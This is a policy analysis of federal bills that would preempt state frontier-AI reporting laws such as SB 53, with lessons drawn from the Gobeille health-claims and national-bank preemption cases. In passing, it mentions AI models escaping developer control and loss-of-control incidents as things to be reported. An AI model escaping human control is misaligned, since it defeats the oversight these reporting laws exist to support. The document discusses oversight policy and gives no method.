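The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident improves on both of the others. It keeps SB 53's deception clause, drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause injury, and avoids the June draft's vague phrase about failed risk mitigation. Large developers would also have to register with the under secretary, who would keep a public list.

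The new test would cover a company that spends billions on AI but has only, say, $100 million in annual revenue. SB 53 treats such a company as a small developer. But only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would be required to have a licensed verifier. A newer laboratory could build a highly capable model before it reached those figures.

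The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As training methods improve, a company may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could then extend the reporting duty to it. The bill directs the under secretary to consider such advances when setting the thresholds, even though it allows only increases.

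For the first time in these proposals, officials could also act on what they learned. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with the right to a hearing and to a challenge in court. A licensed verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

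No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This limit looks like a response to June 12, when the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model and the company suspended access for everyone. Bullock and Cato both treat the episode as a reason to legislate, because the government had improvised a licensing system without clear rules.

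The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft. According to the sponsors' summary, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the word "new" apparently does not exempt laws already in force. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive because they fall outside the three areas. The bill appears to have no expiry date, which would make it riskier for the states than the draft but would also keep the federal duties in place.

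Obernolte's office released the bill with a statement from Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, who praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards and said that input from researchers and civil society had made it more targeted.

### The Senate talks and the blocked bill

In September, Reuters reported that senators were drafting a bill with stronger powers. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led the talks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays the report, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override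 state AI laws.

The senators had published no text by mid-September, so only a rough comparison with SB 53 is possible. A duty of care alone would not give officials information. It would let people sue a careless company, and the facts would come out in the lawsuit, usually after the harm. Officials would probably learn more if they had the power to block releases, because they would need to examine a model before deciding whether to block it.

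How much federal officials learned would depend on who ran the tests, the main point in dispute. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. That requirement would give federal officials compulsory access to frontier models. No state has such access, and CAISI gets it only when developers agree.

The bill's reported power over releases would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Cruz described the work as addressing biological and nuclear threats. If the bill covered only those, it would omit cyberattacks and loss of control, both of which SB 53 covers. The reported terms mention neither incident reports nor regular reports on internal use, so replacing SB 53 with this bill could eliminate both unless a later draft or an agency rule restored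 them.

The Senate also had a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. On September 29, the day Trump and six companies signed the Accord, the bill's supporters tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote. One senator objected, which was enough to block it. The defeat therefore shows little about how many senators support compulsory reviews, but it left the Accord's voluntary audits without a legal requirement.

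### What an 18-month gap would cost

Even a strong federal reporting duty would leave a gap if state duties ended before it took effect. Suppose Congress passes a law on March 1, 2027 that ends state reporting duties that day but leaves federal reporting to a rule that the Commerce Department takes 18 months to finish. Federal reports would not begin until September 1, 2028.

Cal OES would not receive six rounds of internal-use summaries from every large developer. If a company discovered on April 10, 2027 that a model had escaped its control and injured someone, SB 53 would have required a report by April 25. Under the new law, no report would be due for almost 17 months, and one might never be due unless the federal rule covered past incidents. Illinois's yearly audits, due to start in 2028, would not begin on time. The gap would be long enough for three crises like the one at OpenAI, where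 less than six months passed between the first warning signs in May 2026 and California's lawsuit that November.

On paper, neither House text includes a delay that long. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to write the main rules. With the same starting date, the rules would be due on August 28, 2027, and developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Incident reports might start sooner, because the bill itself defines an incident. But the government would first have to appoint the under secretary, set up an office and find a secure way to receive the reports.

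Eighteen months may be realistic. Commerce had 90 days to publish its list of onerous state laws, but almost nine months after the deadline, it appears not to have done so. The Biden administration's reporting rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it. Companies or states could also challenge a new rule in court.

Congress could avoid the gap by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. The federal railroad safety law works in a similar way. Developers would have to spend a few more months filing reports they already know how to write.

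### Ceiling or floor

Both House texts would set a ceiling on frontier reporting, meaning states could not require more than federal law does. Preemption can instead set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed.

Trump has been the most prominent supporter of a ceiling. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation that favors a single standard, quotes his demand that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. Obernolte and Trahan argued in a joint op-ed that AI's risks do not stop at state lines and that protections that depend on a person's zip code are not enough. That is a good argument for national duties, but a federal floor would also create them.

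Cato offers a more specific defense of the June draft by comparing it to car regulation, where the federal government sets safety rules for manufacturing and the states govern driving. But Cato doubts that this division would last, because companies may still adopt one state's rule on the use of AI as a national standard. The comparison also fits design rules better than reporting rules, since a company can easily send a report to several offices.

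Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". In a statement the group published in MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, he said the draft turned the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made the same complaint. Carson's group also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Governor Newsom has also asked for a floor.

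Bullock takes a middle position. He would accept one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports with stronger federal versions. He considers the June draft harmful on balance because it would bar many more state laws, including ones not yet written. States have found it much easier to pass AI laws than Congress has, so a bar could freeze the rules at what seemed sensible in 2026.

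The June draft would block most of the wider reporting that California recommended in November, along with the state's proposed limits on computing power for self-improving AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, California could perhaps still limit computing power, since a limit is not a transparency rule, but it could not require the reports it would need to set that limit sensibly.

On reporting alone, the critics have the better argument. Bullock argues persuasively that serious oversight needs federal money, expertise and rulemaking, but Congress can provide all three without stopping states from requiring more information from companies. The ceiling on state requirements is mainly a political concession to Republicans who dislike federal duties on AI companies but might accept them if Congress preempts the state laws. A strong federal duty could justify that concession if it started on time and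 did not expire. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to such a trade than the June draft did.

### After the midterms

Neither House text had become law when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 was sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, and lists no later step. Before the August recess, Cruz canceled a committee session to amend and vote on legislation in order to concentrate on child safety. In September, he said his committee might hold one.

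Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce theirs again. Republicans control both chambers until then and could try to attach preemption to a last-minute bill, as they tried to do in 2025. They would need Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Democrats have less reason to compromise now that they are about to take over.

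The new majorities will probably scrutinize any federal ceiling on state rules more closely. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, whose senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, led the fight against the moratorium. But Trahan, a Democrat on the House committee that would handle the bill, has already shown that she will accept preemption in return for federal oversight.

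Democrats could instead pass a reporting law that sets minimum requirements and lets states add to them, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Trump cannot get preemption through Congress without Democratic votes. In the meantime, SB 53 stays in force and New York's law takes effect on January 1.

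## What happened when federal law displaced state oversight of health plans and banks

Congress has not yet preempted a state law on frontier AI, so nobody can directly measure what information officials would lose. But federal law has already cut off information to state officials in two other fields. In 2016 the Supreme Court stopped states from requiring many employers' health plans to report medical claims. Federal law also keeps states from inspecting national banks, and for several years it kept them from inspecting the companies those banks owned. The health case offers better evidence of the loss because researchers could count the missing records.

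### Why Vermont lost its claims data

Vermont runs an all-payer claims database, which collects records of medical bills from insurers, public programs and other payers. States use these databases to compare prices and find waste. Minnesota, for example, concluded from its records that two of every three emergency-room visits were for conditions that doctors could have treated just as well outside a hospital.

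Many large employers "self-insure", meaning they pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurance company only to process the claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, governs these self-insured plans. Vermont required data from these plans too.

The insurer Liberty Mutual had a self-insured plan for its staff that covered more than 80,000 people nationwide but only 137 in Vermont, too few for the plan itself to have to report. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which processed the plan's claims, served several thousand Vermonters and did have to report. In August 2011 Vermont subpoenaed Blue Cross's records, threatening fines of up to $2,000 a day and a suspension of up to six months. Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross not to comply and sued, partly because it feared that disclosing confidential data would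 breach its duties to the plan's members.

ERISA preempts state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. Almost any law relates to a benefit plan in some way, so the Supreme Court has narrowed the phrase. ERISA preempts a state law if, among other things, the law governs "a central matter of plan administration" or interferes with nationally uniform administration. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Court held 6–2 that Vermont's law did both. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion treats reporting and record-keeping as essential parts of ERISA's uniform system.

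Vermont argued that its law had a different purpose from ERISA's. ERISA's reports help the Labor Department catch plans that mismanage money, while Vermont wanted to know what care its residents received and what it cost. The Court thought the difference in purpose did not matter. It also rejected the state's appeal to its traditional power over public health, and it did not require Liberty Mutual to prove that reporting had cost it anything.

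The same reasoning would put state AI laws at risk if Congress used similar wording. If a federal law required developers to report on biological weapons and preempted state laws "related to" frontier AI development, California could also lose its reports on loss of control, even though no federal official would be asking for them.

The outcome in *Gobeille* also did not depend on whether the federal government was collecting the data. Kennedy noted that the Labor Secretary could exempt plans from reporting altogether, and had already exempted self-insured health plans from an annual financial report. In the Court's view, those decisions belonged to federal authorities, so states could not require plans to report information that the federal government had chosen not to collect.

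Justice Ginsburg pointed out in her dissent that the two kinds of report had little in common. The federal form that the majority cited collected yearly totals in a few boxes, whereas Vermont collected individual claims. She also doubted that Vermont's requirement burdened employers, since Blue Cross already had the information on its computers and only had to send it in the right format.

### Breyer's suggestion

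Justice Breyer joined the majority because he worried that plans covering 93 million Americans could face 50 or more conflicting sets of reporting rules. But he thought the states could still get the data through the Labor Department, which could require plans to report what states needed, including some items that only one state wanted. In his view, the department could also authorize a state to collect its own data and share it with the federal government.

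This plan was sensible because it would have spared employers dozens of formats while giving the states most of what they had before. But Ginsburg found it "unsettling" to leave states "dependent on a federal agency's grace", especially for a task that had little to do with the department's main job under ERISA. The Court also did not decide whether the department could demand data as detailed as Vermont's, although Breyer evidently thought it could.

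### The missing records

According to Ginsburg's dissent, self-insured employer plans supplied about 20% of Vermont's database. The state still lacks much of that information. *GMCB / VHCURES* (Andrews, 2025), a presentation to Vermont legislators, reported that the database covered everyone on Medicare or Medicaid but only about 60% of people with commercial insurance.

Oregon's data shrank as soon as companies began leaving out data from self-insured plans in early 2016. Schubert (2017), in *Impact of Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Decision*, measured a drop of about $300 million in commercial claims and about a million "member months" (one member month is one person's coverage for one month). Companies that sent corrections to data from before the ruling could also overwrite what self-insured plans had already submitted.

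In Massachusetts, the number of commercially insured people in the database fell by 38%. Before the ruling, researchers could match 95% of the people who died of opioid overdoses to a record in the database, but by 2021 they could match fewer than 80%. The losses were largest in the suburbs, and the share of white residents in the data fell. A health official using the database to study overdoses would therefore have had fewer records and a less representative sample.

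A committee that Congress set up to advise the Labor Department found the same pattern nationally. The State All Payer Claims Databases Advisory Committee's *Report with Recommendations Under Section 735* (2021) says that submissions of commercial claims had "fallen precipitously across states", mainly because of the ruling. It lists total health spending and patient safety among the things that had become harder to study.

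The ruling still allowed plans to report voluntarily, and some do. According to CHIA's *Regulatory Questions for APCDs Related to SCOTUS*, guidance from the Massachusetts agency that runs the state's database, legal scholars agreed that states could still require claims processors to send the data as long as each employer had a chance to refuse. But the advisory committee could not tell to what extent employers were actually making that decision. The ruling was meant to spare plans extra administration, but it also created some, because processors that used to send all their commercial claims together had to work out which ones belonged to ERISA plans and remove them if an employer objected.

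The databases remained useful. ASPE's *Linking State Health Care Data to Inform Policymaking* (2022), a federal health department paper published with a longer RAND Corporation study, estimates that self-insured plans cover 105 million of the 157 million Americans with insurance through an employer. Most of those plans probably come under ERISA. But RAND notes that researchers can sometimes learn about workers missing from the databases by studying similar workers whose employers buy ordinary insurance. In Massachusetts, the same hospital charged the two groups somewhat different prices, but the gap was small compared with the differences between hospitals. States also kept building databases. Almost 20 states had one or were setting one up in 2016, and Andrews counted 25 in operation by 2025.

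### The federal substitute that mostly did not follow

The Labor Department seemed at first to be doing roughly what Breyer had suggested. In July 2016, less than five months after the ruling, it proposed a major expansion of the annual report that benefit plans file. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Annual Reporting and Disclosure* (2016), group health plans with fewer than 100 participants would have had to file basic information, most of them for the first time. *Next Steps for APCDs* (2016), from NASHP, an organization that works with state health officials, reports that the department asked for comments on its new health form, Schedule J, in light of *Gobeille*.

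States wanted more than Schedule J offered. In comments that September, NASHP (2016) argued that the department already had the authority to require claims data. It warned that if filing Schedule J satisfied all of a plan's reporting obligations, the department would lose the chance to collect more information. The warning applies equally to the limited disclosure form the FCC might adopt for AI developers.

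Schedule J never took effect. Groom Law Group's *Agencies Propose Extensive Form 5500 Amendments* describes the 2016 package as "controversial and never finalized". The Biden administration's reporting rule for AI developers was also never finalized.

In December 2020, Congress gave the Labor Department one year to create a standard format for health plans to send claims to state databases, but it made the reporting voluntary (GovInfo, *Standardized reporting format*). The American Benefits Council (2021), which represents large employers, took the word "voluntary" as confirmation that states could not compel reporting.

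The advisory committee finished its work in 2021 and recommended a common format that states, insurers and data companies had already developed together, so most of the technical work was done. But as of August 2026, nearly five years after its deadline, the U.S. Department of Labor did not appear to have issued a format. Its *State All Payer Claims Databases Advisory Committee* page still listed only the committee's papers. Congress had also authorized grants for state databases, but ASPE reported in June 2022 that Congress had not yet funded them.

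The federal government has filled part of the gap in other ways. The Horton Group's *Reminder RxDC Reports Due June 1 2026* (2026) explains that all group health plans, including self-insured ones, must send federal agencies a yearly report on drug and health spending. Since July 2022, plans have also had to publish the prices they negotiate with hospitals and doctors. Both requirements apply nationwide, which no state could have achieved. But spending totals and price lists do not show which patients received which treatment, so they can't replace claims data in studies of overdoses or the quality of care.

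Freedman, Green and Landon (2016), in *All-Payer Claims Databases*, called the ruling a major blow but thought it might "paradoxically" improve the databases' prospects. Almost ten years later, Mansoor and Telano (2026), in *All-Payer Claims Databases & Primary Care Investment Report*, still listed the "ERISA data gap" among the main barriers to using the databases.

### Who may inspect a national bank

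American banks can get a charter from a state or from the federal government. Banks with a federal charter, called national banks, are supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury. Since the 1860s, federal law has largely reserved "visitorial powers" over national banks to federal officials. This is an old term for a government's right to inspect a corporation's books and make it obey the law. Congress has allowed a few exceptions. For example, state auditors may look at a national bank's records if they have reasonable cause to believe it is breaking state law on unclaimed property.

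In January 2004 the Comptroller issued two rules that sharply limited states' power over national banks. One declared that state laws did not apply if they "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's use of its federal powers, which freed national banks from many state restrictions on mortgage lending. The other barred state officials from examining national banks, demanding their records or prosecuting enforcement actions against them, except where federal law allowed it. The Comptroller applied this second rule even where the bank had to obey the state law in question. A 2001 rule had already given a national bank's operating subsidiaries the same protection from state law as the bank itself.

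Michigan challenged the protection for subsidiaries. The state required mortgage companies to register, file annual reports and let inspectors examine their records. Wachovia Mortgage did so until 2003, when it became a subsidiary of Wachovia Bank, a national bank. It gave up its registration about three months later. In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Michigan could no longer supervise the company. The state lost access to the company's records because the company had changed owners, even though it still made the same kind of loans.

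New York's dispute was over the banks themselves. In 2005, Attorney General Eliot Spitzer saw federal data suggesting that several banks had charged Black and Hispanic borrowers high interest rates more often than white borrowers. He asked the banks for internal records to check whether they had broken New York's fair-lending law. The Comptroller and the Clearing House Association, a trade group of large banks, sued. The lower courts blocked both the inquiry and any state lawsuit.

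The Supreme Court partly reversed this in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), by five votes to four. Justice Scalia distinguished between a government supervising a company and enforcing its laws in court. New York could sue a national bank for breaking a valid state law and obtain documents through the lawsuit, like any other litigant, but it could not issue its own subpoenas beforehand. An attorney general therefore had to gather enough evidence to sue before compelling the bank to provide more, which is difficult if the evidence is in the bank's files.

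Congress changed the rules again in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. The act confirmed the right to sue that states had won in *Cuomo*, ended the special protection for subsidiaries and made it harder for the Comptroller to preempt state consumer laws. These provisions took effect in July 2011.

| What state officials could do | After the 2004 rules | After *Watters* (2007) | After *Cuomo* (2009) | Since July 2011 |
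| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routinely inspect a national bank | No | No | No | No |
| Inspect its mortgage subsidiary | No, though Michigan disputed this | No | No | Yes |
| Subpoena the bank before suing | No | No | No | No |
| Sue the bank under a valid state law | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Michigan went more than eight years without the right to inspect companies like Wachovia Mortgage, a period that included both the housing boom and the crash. Congress restored that right only after the crash. A bank can still avoid state inspection by moving its mortgage business from a subsidiary into the bank itself.

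### What the bank cases show about information

Most research on bank preemption concerns consumer protection. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2017) studied states whose laws against predatory lending stopped applying to national banks in 2004. It estimates that preemption raised annual lending by about 11% from 2004 to 2006. House prices and employment rose faster as a result, and then fell sharply. Critics of the Comptroller of the Currency cite such findings to argue that preemption made the crisis worse. The Comptroller's office replied that lenders outside its supervision had made most of the subprime loans.

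Whoever is right, this is evidence about what happens when states lose the power to restrict loans. A state could have had all of a national bank's records and still been unable to stop the bank's riskiest lending. The finding is therefore of little use for judging disclosure laws such as SB 53.

There is less evidence about how much information states lost. Michigan stopped receiving Wachovia Mortgage's annual reports and could not inspect its books, and New York could not get the lending records it had asked for. But nobody seems to have measured how much information states lost nationwide, or whether they would have noticed the housing crisis sooner with better access. Many states could inspect independent mortgage companies throughout the boom and did not prevent the crisis.

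New York's inquiry also shows how federal disclosure can help a state that has no right to inspect. Spitzer got his lead from loan data that the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to publish. A federal AI law that displaced state reporting could likewise leave states with leads if it required detailed public reports. The reports would help states much less if they went only to a federal office that kept them secret, as bank examiners generally do with their findings.

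### Federal regulators that already had the power

Both precedents differ from frontier AI in that a federal regulator could already compel companies to provide information. The Comptroller's examiners work inside the largest national banks and can see almost any record. When Michigan lost its access to Wachovia Mortgage, the public lost a second inspector, who might have noticed or cared about different things, but a federal official still had the right to find out what the company was doing.

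Frontier AI has no comparable inspector, because CAISI needs the developer's consent and the FTC needs a reason to investigate. Preemption would therefore probably do more harm in AI than it did in the bank cases.

The health case is a closer match, because the Labor Department had broad powers and still did not collect the claims. This suggests that allowing an agency to require reports is not enough. The agency may have other priorities, industry may object, and a new administration may drop an unfinished proposal. An agency that does use its powers can also stop. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and empowered it to examine large banks, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting director told staff to cease all examinations. States still could not inspect national banks in its place.

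In one respect, though, *Gobeille* may make it look harder to replace state reporting with federal reporting than it would be for AI. The Labor Department's job under ERISA is to protect workers' benefits, and it had little reason of its own to care what Vermont's hospitals charged. A federal office created to monitor catastrophic risk from AI would want to read developers' reports. The FRONTIER Act would also require the main reports by statute, so the office would not have to decide whether to require them. *Gobeille* is a stronger warning against a bill that preempts state reporting and leaves federal reporting to an agency's discretion.

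### The small number of frontier developers

Breyer's argument for a single federal system was strong mainly because so many employers were involved. An employer with workers in every state might have had to send millions of claims to dozens of databases in slightly different formats, including in states where its plan covered only a hundred or so people. The argument is much weaker for AI, where a few large developers face three nearly identical state laws.

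The small number of companies also makes voluntary reporting less reliable. If half the employers in Massachusetts withhold their claims, researchers can still learn much about hospital prices from the other half. But officials cannot estimate what an unreleased OpenAI model can do by studying one of Anthropic's. If the developer with the most capable model or the worst accident does not report, the government may lack the most important information, however many other reports it receives.

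Timing also matters more for AI. Claims data that arrive a year late are still useful for studying prices, but a year-old incident report is little help in an emergency. A delay like the one after *Gobeille*, or even the shorter gap the current bills could leave, would therefore do more damage.

A federal replacement would, however, be much easier to build for AI than it was for health care. Officials would already know most of the companies, and they would not need to reconcile 25 databases or agree on a format for millions of records. If the law required developers to send incident reports, one small office with a secure inbox could start receiving them within weeks.
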